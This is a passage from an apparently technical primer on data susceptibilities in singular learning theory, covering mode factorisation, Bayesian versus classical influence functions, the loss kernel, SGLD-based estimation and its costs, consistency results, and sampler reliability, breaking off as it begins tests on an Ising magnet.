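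For a single attention head, the susceptibility and the rate of change of the head's local learning coefficient (LLC) both contain the covariance −Cov_C[K, ΔL], in which only the head's weights vary. The susceptibility also contains the term for the rest of the network, and the rate of change contains the extra average above, so neither quantity determines the other. One can call the susceptibility a measure of how the head's part of the loss surface responds to data, but a negative value does not imply that the head's LLC would fall.

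### Peaks when a model reorganises

Degenerate models can also change their effective structure as the posterior tightens. Plummer sampled the posteriors of three small models over a wide range of inverse temperatures and tracked one observable in each:

- In a mixture of two Gaussians with means μ and −μ, the observable was the absolute value of μ.
- In reduced-rank regression, which predicts several outputs through a coefficient matrix of limited rank, it was the matrix's second singular value. This fell towards zero as β rose, leaving a matrix of lower rank.
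- In a two-layer network with ten hidden units, it was the effective number of active units, a measure that equals ten if all units contribute equally and one if a single unit does all the work. This also fell, as redundant units became inactive.

Plummer's susceptibility is β times the variance of the observable. In the magnet analogy, it is the observable's response to a field that acts on it directly, while the data distribution stays the same. The susceptibility peaked at an intermediate temperature in all three models. Plummer interprets these peaks as points where the posterior moves between effective structures.

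A peak alone is weak evidence for such a transition. For example, in a model with one weight w, a standard Gaussian prior and the loss w²/2, the observable w² has variance 2/(1 + t)². Multiplied by β, this variance peaks at t = 1, where the data begin to outweigh the prior, even though nothing reorganises in the model. In the mixture, Plummer describes the transition as a choice between the mirror-image settings μ and −μ, but |μ| is the same for both, so this choice cannot cause a peak in the variance of |μ|. Plummer calls the experiments illustrative and does not offer a full theory of the peaks.

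The results are relevant to data susceptibilities because of the bound on the covariance. An observable with a large variance can respond strongly to new data, but its response will still be small if it varies independently of the loss gap.

### Patterns in the data

The size of a response also depends on which patterns a probe strengthens. Chen and Murfet define patterns through the conditional probabilities q(y | x), arranged as a matrix with a column for each context x of a given length and a row for each next token y. They use singular value decomposition to split this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over contexts with a pattern over next tokens and has a strength called its singular value.

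*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates modes with what follows a full stop, either a capitalised word or a new line. The decomposition gives a uniform mode, the average mixture of the two continuations, and a contrast mode, which separates contexts that favour capitals from contexts that favour new lines. Suppose two contexts are equally common, and a capital follows the first 90% of the time while a new line follows the second 90% of the time. The singular values are then about 0.71 for the uniform mode and 0.57 for the contrast mode. If both contexts had a 50:50 split, the contrast mode would have a singular value of zero.

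Each pair of a context and a next token has a propensity s_αβ(xy) for each combination of a context pattern α and a next-token pattern β. It is the loading of x on α times the loading of y on β. The loss on any token is a weighted sum of a fixed set of functions of the weights, Φ_αβ(w), with the propensities as the weights in that sum. In the example, the function for the contrast mode is proportional to the loss on the two typical continuations minus the loss on the two exceptions. Because a covariance is linear, the susceptibility of a component C splits up in the same way:

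χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄, with χ_αβ = −Cov[A_C, Φ_αβ]

The constant χ̄ makes the average over the training distribution zero. The propensities depend on the data distribution and not on the network. The mode susceptibilities χ_αβ depend on the network and the training distribution, but not on the chosen token. Stacking many tokens and many components turns the equation into a product of two tables:

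response matrix = (data to modes) × (modes to components)

up to the constant for each component. Gordon and colleagues use this to explain why similar tokens have similar susceptibilities. If y follows x for nearly the same reasons that y′ follows x′, their propensities are close, and so are their responses across all components. The converse can fail. Two tokens that differ only in a mode to which no component responds will also have similar susceptibilities.

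Baker and colleagues had derived the factorisation for whole probe distributions, assuming that a probe changes which tokens follow each context but not how often each context occurs. GitHub code and court opinions violate this assumption because they contain different contexts from ordinary text. The single-token version does not need this assumption, and averaging it over a probe's tokens extends the result to any probe whose contexts have non-zero probability in the training distribution.

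The factorisation is exact, but any other complete set of orthogonal patterns would give a similar product, because the result follows from linear algebra. It also does not identify the modes. With a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and contexts of one token, there are 25 million combinations of patterns but only sixteen attention heads in the model of Baker and colleagues, so many different pairs of tables multiply to the same response matrix. For contexts of realistic length, nobody knows q(y | x) well enough to compute the modes directly. Researchers therefore apply principal component analysis or clustering to the measured responses and interpret the results as mixtures of modes, a hypothesis that the theorem does not prove.

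The interpretation is most plausible when a token has a large propensity for only a few modes, and when its context pattern and next-token pattern belong to the same mode. This is the case when each context has exactly one possible continuation, but not in the example with capitals and new lines. There, every combination of a context and a next token has propensities of magnitude about 0.71 for all four combinations of patterns, differing only in sign.

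Small modes may be undetectable in practice. Chen and Murfet prove that, under assumptions about how weakly a model's gradients depend on the long tail of modes, LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends on the data. The estimates then describe a simplified distribution without those modes. They use this to explain why the estimates can be reliable at weights that do not exactly minimise the expected loss. They also compare the inverse temperature t to a resolution dial, since a higher t makes the posterior more sensitive to small differences in loss. If learning a pattern lowers the average loss by 0.001, it raises the probability of a weight setting by only 3% at t = 30, but by a factor of about 2.7 at t = 1,000. Their theorem concerns the LLC, but it plausibly extends to susceptibilities because both quantities use the same posterior and the same excess loss.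 If it does, a near-zero response to a rare pattern could mean that t was too low to detect the pattern, even if some component of the network handles it.

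## How Bayesian and classical influence functions are related

When the loss surface is a bowl, the leading part of a susceptibility is the classical influence function divided by t. Statisticians developed the influence function to measure how much a fitted model depends on single observations. Machine-learning researchers now use it for training-data attribution, which means estimating how a model's outputs depend on individual training examples. For example, an engineer might want to know which photographs led a classifier to mistake a wolf for a dog, because some may be mislabeled. The direct test is to retrain the classifier without each suspect photograph in turn, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes this leave-one-out retraining as typically infeasible.

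### The classical formula

Let L(w) be the average loss over n training examples and w* its minimum. Giving example i an extra weight ε means minimising L(w) + ε ℓᵢ(w) instead, and ε = −1/n removes the example. The gradient is zero at the new minimum w(ε):

∇L(w(ε)) + ε ∇ℓᵢ(w(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε = 0 gives H w′(0) + ∇ℓᵢ = 0, where H is the Hessian at w*. The minimum therefore moves at the rate

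w′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

and the chain rule turns this movement into a change in the loss on a test example j:

IF(i, j) = −∇ℓⱼᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

A negative value means that extra weight on i lowers the loss on j. In the Gaussian-mean model from earlier, the loss on an observation y is (y − w)²/2, the optimum is 0 and H is 1. A training observation of 2 has gradient −2 and a test observation of 3 has gradient −3, so the influence is −6. If the 2 is one of 100 observations with mean 0, the formula predicts that removing it will raise the test loss by 6/100 = 0.06. Removing it actually moves the mean to −2/99 and raises the test loss by 0.0608.

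Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg set out classical influence functions for regression in the 1970s and 1980s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to modern machine-learning models in 2017. The derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, that the Hessian there is invertible, and that training reached the minimum. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires the minimum to be unique only within a neighbourhood of w*, but keeps the other two conditions. Neural networks usually meet neither. Their loss has flat directions, so H cannot be inverted, and if training stopped early, the formula describes how a minimum that the network never reached would move.

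### Damping and EK-FAC

The usual fix for a Hessian H that has no inverse is damping, which replaces H with H + δI for some positive number δ. This is equivalent to adding the penalty (δ/2)‖w − w*‖² to the loss, so the damped formula describes how the minimum of the penalised loss would move. It weights a direction of curvature a by 1/(a + δ). With δ = 10, a direction of curvature 1 gets ten times the weight of one of curvature 100, compared with a hundred times without damping.

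In *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022), Juhan Bae and co-authors found that for neural networks the damped formula often poorly predicts the result of retraining without the example. It better approximates what happens if one starts from the trained network and adds the example's loss, while penalising changes in the weights or in the network's predictions on its training data. They named this quantity the proximal Bregman response function. It uses the trained network's own predictions as the reference, so w* need not be a minimum of the training loss.

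Size is a separate problem. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC, makes the inverse affordable in several steps:

- It replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, a related measure of curvature that is never negative in any direction.
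- It ignores interactions between layers.
- It approximates each layer's block by a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. In the example, these have a million entries each.
- It re-estimates the curvature along the axes that the two small matrices define.

Roger Grosse and colleagues used influence functions in 2023 to study language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Kreer and colleagues point out that EK-FAC's structural errors remain no matter how much data is used to fit it. EK-FAC also handles only linear and convolutional layers. A newer method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC estimate and corrects it iteratively, which takes hundreds of extra updates for each test example. Other methods simplify further. TRAK treats the model as linear in its weights and compresses the gradients by random projection before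 correcting for curvature. GradSim drops the inverse Hessian and multiplies the two gradients directly.

### The Bayesian influence function

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) replaces the loss at the optimum with its posterior average. Kreer and colleagues define it as the derivative of an observable's posterior average with respect to the weight on one training example. If the observable is the loss on a test example j, the identity derived earlier gives

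BIF(i, j) = −Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ]

This is a susceptibility whose observable is a per-example loss, except that Kreer and colleagues do not subtract L from ℓᵢ, and they write the training loss as a sum, which absorbs the factor t. Here L is an average, so the posterior average of ℓⱼ changes with ε at the rate −t Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ].

The classical limit follows from the covariance formula for a bowl-shaped loss. To leading order, Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ] is ∇ℓᵢᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓⱼ / t, so

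−t Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ] = IF(i, j) + terms of order 1/t

The Gaussian-mean model shows the size of the correction. At t = 100 the posterior has variance 0.01, and up to constants the two losses are w²/2 − 2w and w²/2 − 3w. The linear parts contribute 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 to the covariance, the quadratic parts contribute 0.00005, and the mixed terms cancel by symmetry. Multiplying their sum, 0.06005, by −100 gives −6.005, whereas the classical formula gives −6. Subtracting L from ℓᵢ removes the extra −0.005 and gives exactly −6. For more complicated losses, third and fourth derivatives also contribute at this order, and no choice of convention removes all of these contributions.

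For neural networks, Kreer and colleagues add a Gaussian pull of strength γ towards w* to the posterior, and the leading term becomes the damped classical formula with δ = γ/t. In the Gaussian example, γ = 300 would reduce the posterior variance from 1/100 to 1/400 and change the influence from about −6 to about −1.5. Their settings give a damping of 3.5 for one language-model experiment (t = 2,000, γ = 7,000) and 100 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs (t = 10, γ = 1,000). The choice of t and γ is part of the definition of what is measured, and they concede that there is no rigorous account of how to make it.

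The choice may even affect the sign of the answer. For a test photograph of a lemon, Kreer and colleagues found that more photographs of oranges would help the classifier according to the BIF but hurt it according to EK-FAC. They suggest that both may be right at different resolutions, because oranges teach the network about fruit in general but also compete with lemons for the label. If so, a higher t might reverse the BIF's sign, but they leave that test to future work. An error in either method could also explain the disagreement.

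The covariance does not require inverting the Hessian, applies to any differentiable architecture, and is defined even at checkpoints that are not minima. But it has to be estimated by sampling, so the estimate is noisy with a finite number of draws, and an imperfect sampler can bias it.

### A model where the methods disagree

In practice, the covariance is useful mainly in flat directions, as a small change to the Gaussian model shows. Suppose the model predicts a mean of w² instead of w, while the true mean is still 0. Up to constants, the loss on an observation y is w⁴/2 − yw², and the average loss is w⁴/2. At w* = 0 the Hessian is zero, and so is the gradient of every per-example loss. The undamped formula is therefore undefined, and the damped formula gives zero influence for any pair of observations.

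The training data still matter, because a little extra weight ε on the observation 2 raises the best value of w² to about 2ε, just as it raised the best w in the original model. With less weight on that observation, the best w² stays at 0 because a square cannot be negative. The table compares how fast the loss on the test observation 3 changes per unit of extra weight on the training observation 2.

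| Quantity | Model with mean w | Model with mean w² |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the minimum | −6 | −6 if the weight rises, 0 if it falls |
| Damped classical formula, with damping close to zero | −6 | 0 |
| Posterior average of the loss, t = 100 and no localisation | −6.005 | −1.51 |
| Loss after one long run of gradient descent with small steps, starting away from 0 | −6 | −3 |

For the w² model, the covariance gives a finite value at the point where the optimum has a different slope on each side. The posterior average of w² is positive even before the change, so it can rise or fall, and its slope is the same on both sides. As t grows, the value approaches about −1.63 and never reaches −6. The covariance measures how the posterior average responds, so it should not be treated as a better estimate of the shift in the optimum.

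### One path and many runs

The last row of the table comes from unrolled differentiation, which tracks a particular training run. At each step, gradient descent updates the weights, and the method also updates r, the derivative of the current weights with respect to ε:

r ← r − η (H r + ∇ℓᵢ)

Here η is the step size, and H and ∇ℓᵢ are evaluated at the current weights. When training uses small batches, H comes from the batch, and the gradient term appears only if the batch contains example i. In the w² model, gradient descent approaches 0 ever more slowly, and the derivative of w² settles at 1 instead of 2, which gives −3. This method can describe a network that stopped training before reaching a minimum, but a naive implementation needs a Hessian at every training step.

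In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues prove that, over a long unrolled run, r converges to the classical value plus a component along flat directions that depends on the history of the run. The classical value is computed with an inverse that leaves out flat directions. The theorem requires that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the run approaches a local minimum, r stays bounded, and ∇ℓᵢ has no component along flat directions. The loss need not be convex. The theorem does not cover the w² model because r grows without limit, even though r's effect on the test loss converges.

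A test of the result used a network trained to predict the strength of concrete mixtures. Late in training, the changes predicted by the two methods had a correlation of about 0.9, and the flat directions contributed almost nothing to them. This is reassuring for small regression tasks, but a language model whose training stops well before convergence is further from the theorem's conditions.

Two training runs on the same data end in different models, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as drawing a sample from a distribution over models. They use the term distributional attribution for predicting how that distribution changes when the training data change. The change in the mean output is only one possible measure. In a regression with one input variable, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions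 vary much more between runs. A method that reports only average effects would miss the importance of the second point.

The distributional view also suggests why earlier studies found that influence functions fail to predict leave-one-out retraining. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained models very little, while two runs on identical data can differ considerably. Comparing single runs therefore mostly measures noise, and testing the prediction takes many runs. This explains a low correlation, but by itself it doesn't show that the influence estimate is accurate.

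Kreer and colleagues describe the BIF as a case of distributional attribution that tracks the mean and uses a posterior as the distribution over models. How well this works depends on whether the posterior resembles the distribution that training produces. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that adds Gaussian noise to gradient steps, converges to a Boltzmann distribution in the long run, and its updates resemble those of ordinary training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use this resemblance to motivate a second theorem. Assuming that the example's loss is the same at every global minimum, they show that for a Boltzmann distribution at very low temperature, moving every sample by the classical influence function gives the best approximation to the perturbed distribution among small smooth shifts.

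The local posterior surrounds one checkpoint, so it cannot represent the differences between runs that end in distant parts of weight space. A local BIF describes the neighbourhood of that checkpoint, whereas retraining from scratch samples from the whole distribution of runs.

### Outputs and components

Attribution links training examples to outputs, while the component susceptibilities of Baker and colleagues link data to parts of the model. Elliott and Murfet express the difference as two matrices. The influence matrix has a row for each test example and a column for each data point. The structural susceptibility matrix has the same columns, but its rows are components, such as attention heads. An entry in the influence matrix is a prediction about the loss on one test example. An entry for a head describes how the average excess loss responds when only that head's weights vary, but not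 which output would change.

Averaging a column of the influence matrix over test examples from the training distribution turns the test loss into L and gives the susceptibility of the excess loss with all weights free. In the Gaussian-mean model, once we subtract L, the training observation 2 has an influence of −6 on a test observation of 3 and +6 on a test observation of −3. Its influences average to zero over the training distribution, which matches the zero susceptibility of the excess loss found earlier.

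One can also compute influences with most of the network fixed. Kreer and colleagues sampled only the attention weights in most of their language-model experiments. The resulting influences still describe changes in the network's outputs, but only those that the attention weights can produce.

### The loss kernel

A covariance is symmetric, so it can also serve as a measure of similarity between two inputs. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, use it this way. Their kernel is

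K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ_z, ℓ_z′]

under the local posterior, which is the BIF without its minus sign. The inputs need not come from the training set. Two inputs have a high value if the same small changes to the weights raise or lower the loss on both. Because inputs with very variable losses can dominate the covariance, the authors usually divide by the two standard deviations to get a correlation.

Suppose a network solves two tasks with separate sets of weights, u and v, and its loss is a sum A(u) + B(v). The Gaussian pull splits into one factor for u and one for v, so the posterior does too. The two sets of weights therefore vary independently, and inputs from different tasks have zero covariance. Adam and colleagues tested this prediction on a two-layer transformer that had learned to add and divide numbers modulo 97, with separate vocabularies for the two operations. Across 10,000 inputs,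 the covariances between addition and division examples clustered narrowly around zero, and those within each task were much larger. A two-dimensional map of the correlations separated the tasks, with a small third cluster for divisions with a dividend of zero.

The authors say they do not know whether the network uses separate weights for the two operations, so the test shows only that the result is consistent with the theory. A near-zero correlation between losses also does not reliably show that they depend on separate weights. In the Gaussian-mean model at t = 100, the losses on observations 0 and 3 have a correlation of only 0.02, although a single weight determines both. The loss on observation 0 is at its minimum at w*, so a small movement in either direction raises it, while the loss on observation 3 rises or falls mainly according to the direction of movement.

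Adam and colleagues then computed the kernel for 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs and Inception-v1, an image classifier from 2014. Photographs with highly correlated losses often shared a colour, texture, shape or type of object. The map separated animals from other things, with fruit and vegetables in between, and dogs, primates and birds occupied neighbouring regions. This arrangement resembles WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning and supplies ImageNet's class hierarchy. The correlation matrix also had blocks similar to those in a matrix of distances between WordNet categories. The map had no coherent structure at the start of training. Broad groups such as animals appeared first, then finer ones such as dogs.

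The network was trained on 1,000 separate class labels, not on the broader categories. But animals that are close in WordNet also tend to look alike, so a measure that used only visual features could recover some of the same hierarchy. The map omits links between photographs of the same class to reduce the effect of shared labels. The results also depend on γ. Because a correlation between losses does not identify a cause, the paper describes the kernel as a source of hypotheses about which inputs a network handles alike. It leaves open how this similarity relates to the more common kind, which compares a network's internal activations on two inputs.

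## Estimating susceptibilities by sampling weights

A susceptibility is a covariance under the posterior. We could calculate it by hand in the Gaussian examples, but for a network with 3 million weights it involves integrals over 3 million dimensions, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They generate many weight settings near the trained model, record the losses at each one, and compute the covariance from those losses.

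### The sampling procedure

The usual sampler is SGLD, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. Its target is the local posterior,

p(w) ∝ exp(−t Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

This is the empirical posterior with a Gaussian centred on the checkpoint w* in place of the prior. The procedure is as follows.

1. Start with the weights at w*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a random minibatch of m stretches of text, and update the weights: w ← w − (ε/2) [t ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise. The noise is Gaussian with variance ε, drawn separately for each weight.
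3. Record the training loss and the loss on every probe or token of interest at the new weights. Each recorded setting is a draw.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times. The resulting sequence of draws is a chain.
5. Run several chains from w*, each with its own random numbers.
6. Compute the sample covariance of the observable and the loss gap, and reverse its sign.

The gradient term in the update moves the weights towards lower loss, as in ordinary training. The second term pulls them back towards w*, more strongly the further they have moved. With these two terms alone, the weights would settle near the bottom of the local basin. The noise keeps them moving, and if ε is small, they spend time in each region roughly in proportion to its probability under the local posterior.

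The early draws are unrepresentative because the chain starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero. Kreer and colleagues therefore discard the first draws in some runs, which is called burn-in.

Recording losses for many tokens takes little compute, because one forward pass over a stretch of 1,024 tokens gives the losses on all 1,023 predictions. For a whole dataset, Baker and colleagues compare the loss on ordinary training text with the loss on a mixture in which every tenth stretch is replaced with one from the probe dataset. If the probe were the training data, the mixture would be identical to the original, so the replacement itself introduces no difference.

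To estimate the BIF from the same draws, Kreer and colleagues record the loss on every training and test example at each draw. They then pool the draws from all chains and compute all the pairwise covariances at once, whereas Baker and colleagues compute an estimate for each chain and average the results. The pooled estimate includes variation between chains, which matters if the chains are too short for each one to explore the whole neighbourhood.

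### What each setting does

The product t = nβ and the strength γ define the posterior, and Baker and colleagues set t = 30 and γ = 300. Because their loss is an average over single predictions, exp(−30L) equals the likelihood of 30 typical tokens. The data therefore constrain the weights only weakly, and in most directions the Gaussian pull confines them more than the data do.

The other settings affect how accurately the chain samples that posterior. For their estimates on whole datasets, Baker and colleagues used a step size ε of 0.001, minibatches of 64 stretches, and 4 chains of 200 draws. For single tokens they used 100 draws per chain and minibatches of 16.

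A quadratic loss shows the trade-off in choosing the step size. In a direction of curvature a, each update reduces the distance from the centre by a fraction c = (ε/2)(ta + γ) and adds noise of variance ε. The variance of the weight settles at ε/(2c − c²), which is 1/(1 − c/2) times the correct value. If c is greater than 2, each update overshoots the centre by more than the original distance, and the chain diverges. The table gives results for t = 30 and γ = 300, with exact gradients and every step recorded.

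| | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the distance to w* that the pull removes per step | 15% | 1.5% |
| Excess variance in a flat direction | 8% | 0.8% |
| Excess variance at curvature 50 | 82% | 5% |
| Curvature above which the chain diverges | 123 | 1,323 |
| Independent draws that 4 chains of 100 draws are worth, in a nearly flat direction | about 95 | about 9 |

A larger step distorts the posterior in steep directions, and a smaller one makes successive draws so similar that they add little information. The last row is for the correlation between a head's excess loss and the loss on one token, which has a standard error of about 0.1 with 95 effective draws. The estimates for all tokens use the same weight samples, so similar tokens have similar errors, and averaging over thousands of tokens does not remove these errors.

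Minibatches also add noise. If a weight's gradient has variance σ² between stretches of text, the variance of this noise is εt²σ²/(4m) times the variance of the noise that the sampler adds deliberately. With Baker and colleagues' settings, this ratio is 0.0035σ² for minibatches of 64 and 0.014σ² for minibatches of 16. The minibatch noise is negligible unless gradients differ greatly between stretches.

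### Sampling one attention head

The component observable needs two sets of chains. In the first set, only the head's weights move, and all other weights stay at their trained values. In the second set, every weight moves. The estimate is

χ̂_C = −mean_C[K ΔL] + mean_C[K] × mean_all[ΔL]

Here K is the excess loss, mean_C is an average over the head's own chains, and mean_all is an average over the chains in which all weights move.

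The second set of samples is necessary because new data also change how much probability the posterior gives to the trained values of the other weights. That change depends on the loss gap when all the network's weights vary.

One set of all-weights chains can be used for every head, which saves computation but means that an error in the chains affects every head. If the chains overestimate ΔL for some token, every head's susceptibility to that token shifts in the same direction, by an amount proportional to the head's average excess loss. The error would look like a response that all heads share.

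The two sets of chains estimate the renormalised susceptibility, which leaves out the density ρ_C of the other weights at their trained values. Elliott and Murfet write ρ_C as a ratio of two normalising integrals, one over the head's weights and one over all weights. SGLD samples weights without computing normalising integrals, so it cannot be used to obtain this ratio.

Standardising each head's values across tokens removes the unknown factor. Gordon and colleagues also subtract each token's average across components, which reduces any response common to all heads, including the shared error described above.

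Elliott and Murfet's two papers describe the effect of standardisation differently. In the primer, the factor cancels for every component. In the companion paper, *Linear Response Estimators*, it cancels exactly only when the observables share the same frozen weights, which different attention heads do not. The descriptions differ because the result depends on which standard deviation one divides by. Dividing each head's values by that head's own standard deviation across tokens cancels any positive constant, whereas dividing by a standard deviation across observables cancels the constant only if it is the same for all of them. The published analyses use the first method, which cancels the factor but also removes any real difference in how strongly two heads respond overall.

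### What it costs

Each component needs its own chains, and this is the main obstacle to studying large models. Baker and colleagues estimate the cost for one checkpoint as

m C (T + kF)

where m is the number of components, C the number of draws (about 100), T the time for one training step, k the number of probe datasets and F the time for one forward pass. For example, suppose that a training step takes as long as three forward passes. Sixteen heads and thirteen probes would then require 16 × 100 × (3 + 13) = 25,600 forward passes, most of them for computing losses on the probes.

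Computing dataset susceptibilities at 29 checkpoints of the 3-million-weight model took ten A100 graphics processors about 20 hours each. The per-token estimates at the final checkpoint took 16 processors 50 hours each, which included more than one random seed. Baker and colleagues also ran the method on two models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models. One checkpoint cost around $2,000 for the model with 410 million weights and $5,000 for the one with 1.4 billion. Both models have 384 attention heads, so the larger one cost about $13 per head.

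Studying a whole training run multiplies these amounts by the number of checkpoints. Baker and colleagues typically space checkpoints logarithmically, and they estimate that the total compute is roughly what it takes to train the model. They expect no theoretical or practical obstacle to applying the method to models with 10 billion weights, and their preliminary work suggests that a subset of the heads may be enough. They are less certain that analyzing a larger model's response matrix would reveal structure as clearly as it did for the small model.

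Estimating the BIF for a model's outputs takes only one set of chains, so the compute required does not include the factor m. It does grow with the number of examples, since each draw requires a forward pass over every training and test example under study.

### From the population to a dataset

The theory uses the expected loss L, but the computation uses Lₙ, the loss on a dataset. Elliott and Murfet justify this replacement in two ways.

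The identity for reweighting single observations is exact for any finite dataset. It is enough for someone who only wants to know how a posterior fitted to that particular dataset would respond to the reweighting.

The second is a theorem about the data distribution. In the companion paper, Elliott and Murfet prove that the difference between the empirical and population covariances approaches zero in probability as t = nβ grows without limit and β falls to zero. In statistical terms, the estimator is consistent. The theorem covers the renormalised susceptibility of one component, including the version with two sets of chains, and it assumes exact draws from both posteriors. It has these main conditions:

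- The weights lie in a closed and bounded region.
- The loss on each data point is real-analytic in the weights, which means that a convergent power series describes it near every point. A network with ReLU units does not satisfy this, because the ReLU function has a kink at zero.
- The loss and the data perturbation have finite fourth moments under the data distribution.
- The observable has "relatively finite variance". It is an average over data points, and the mean square of the individual contributions may not exceed a fixed multiple of their mean, at any weights away from the minimum.

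Under stronger moment conditions, such as finite eighth moments for both the loss and the perturbation, the estimator is also asymptotically unbiased, meaning that its average over possible datasets approaches the population value.

The Gaussian-mean model illustrates why β must approach zero. The mean of n observations typically differs from the true mean by 1/√n, so the empirical posterior is off-centre by that amount. Its width is 1/√(nβ), which equals the offset at β = 1. Under the population posterior, w and w²/2 are uncorrelated. If the sample mean is one standard error above zero, their correlation under the empirical posterior is 0.82 at β = 1 but only 0.14 at β = 0.01. A small β makes the posterior wide enough that chance variation in the sample matters little.

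Baker and colleagues drew their minibatches from a sample of a million stretches. If n is one million, then t = 30 gives β = 0.00003, so this source of error is probably small. The limit's other condition, that t is large, is met less well, since t is only 30.

For the excess loss, the theorem also does not guarantee a small relative error. It shows that the absolute difference between two covariances approaches zero, but in a regular model both covariances shrink as 1/t² anyway, so the estimate may still not be accurate to within, say, 10%. The lemmas in the proof are more encouraging, because they compare the leading terms of the separate averages and give relative differences of order √β. However, the theorem itself gives no rate and no error for finite n.

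Another limitation is that the proof uses a form of the loss that is zero at the minimum, which here means that some weights reproduce the true distribution exactly. No transformer does this for natural text. The variance condition is also hard to check for a language model, because it concerns weights throughout the region.

### From the whole posterior to one neighbourhood

Replacing the full posterior with the local one changes the quantity being estimated, and no theorem shows that the two posteriors give similar covariances. Baker and colleagues make the replacement partly because sampling the full posterior is computationally infeasible.

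The Gaussian around w* could formally be a prior in the consistency theorem, but the theorem describes the limit of large t, where the Gaussian's fixed pull toward w* becomes negligible compared with the data. In practice, that pull does much to keep the sampled weights near w*. A prior should also be independent of the data, whereas w* comes from training on them.

Elliott and Murfet compare the local posterior with a simulated magnet. Below the critical temperature, the spins are mostly up or mostly down. Both arrangements are equally probable, and the spins mostly agree in each, so the true covariances between spins are large. But a simulation that starts with mostly upward spins stays there, so the covariances estimated from it are close to zero. A chain near w* similarly misses any variation between distant solutions, so it does not estimate the full Bayesian response.

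### Checkpoints that are not minima

Training rarely ends at a minimum of the expected loss, and Elliott and Murfet do not bound the effect of treating w* as one. The covariance identity still holds, but its interpretation changes because the excess loss has a first-order term whenever its gradient at w* is nonzero.

A model with one weight illustrates the effect. Suppose that t = 30 and γ = 300, and that the loss and the loss gap both have curvature 10. If w* minimizes the loss, the covariance of the excess loss with the loss gap is 0.00014, whatever the slope of the loss gap. If the loss instead has a slope of 0.2 at w*, the covariance depends on the slope of the loss gap there. It is 0.00029 when that slope is 1. When the slope is −1, the covariance is −0.00004, which reverses the sign of the susceptibility.

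The additional term is a product of two gradients, much like a classical influence function. It could therefore contribute most at early checkpoints, such as the random weights at step 0. Changes in susceptibility during training could then partly reflect how close the network is to a minimum. The estimator does not separate this contribution from the curvature effects emphasised in the theory.

### How well the samplers work

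SGLD draws approximate samples, and Elliott and Murfet's theorem does not cover the resulting error. They cite Sebastian Vollmer, Konstantinos Zygalakis and Teh, who showed that SGLD with a constant step size remains biased however long it runs. The excess variance in the table above is a simple example of this bias. The standard proofs that SGLD converges to the right distribution rely on assumptions that probably fail for the degenerate loss surfaces of neural networks.

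Since no proof is available, Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland built a benchmark, *From Global to Local* (2025), using models whose local volume scaling is already known. The local learning coefficient summarises this scaling. They ran five common samplers on models with up to about 100 million weights and checked whether each one recovered the known scaling.

The most effective sampler was a version of SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which scales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. It takes smaller steps in steep directions, which reduces the bias shown in the table without slowing movement in flat directions. The samplers extracted non-trivial local information, although their global convergence has not been proved.

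This is the most direct evidence that the sampling step works, but it concerns a different quantity. The local learning coefficient depends on the average excess loss, a single number for each point, while a susceptibility depends on how the excess loss covaries with the loss on a particular token. A sampler whose errors in steep and flat directions cancel could estimate the average correctly and still get the susceptibility wrong.

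The benchmark also gives some reason for caution about the earliest results, because Baker and colleagues used SGLD without RMSProp. Kreer and colleagues likewise found that preconditioned samplers gave better results over a wider range of settings.

There is little evidence on how sensitive the estimates are to the settings. Kreer and colleagues varied the settings for an image classifier and found that the BIF predicted retraining results about equally well over a wide range. Their score is a rank correlation, so an error that multiplied all influences by the same factor would not change it. They found sampling harder for language models.

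Baker and colleagues name sampling quality as the main limitation of the method for estimating component susceptibilities, and write that the effect of the SGLD settings on their estimates "remains poorly understood". Successive draws are correlated, and running several chains only partly compensates for this.

Because t and γ are part of what is measured, dependence on them is not necessarily an error. A reliable estimate should, however, change little with the step size, the minibatch size and the number of draws, which are only settings of the sampler. Checking this first would help show whether a change in a susceptibility at another t or γ comes from the network or from the sampler.

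## Tests on systems whose structure is known

Nobody can look up the true function of an attention head, so a wrong reading of its susceptibilities may go unnoticed. Researchers can catch such a mistake in a system they built, because they can compare the reading with the system's actual structure. Four studies do this with different amounts of prior knowledge. Two use simulated magnets and small programs, whose structure the researchers know completely. A third trains agents to find cheese in a grid, where the agents' behaviour is easy to check but the network's representation of it is not. The fourth trains networks on physical data generated by a known law.

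### A magnet with a wall

Elliott and Murfet simulated an Ising magnet with 20 × 20 spins. They removed a column of spins down the middle to make a wall, leaving one spin in place as a gap. They chose a probe spin in the left half and measured its covariance with the total spin of each half. Each covariance, multiplied by β, is the rate at which that half's magnetisation would respond to a weak field on the probe alone. If the method works, it should be possible to tell from the two numbers which side of the wall the probe is on.

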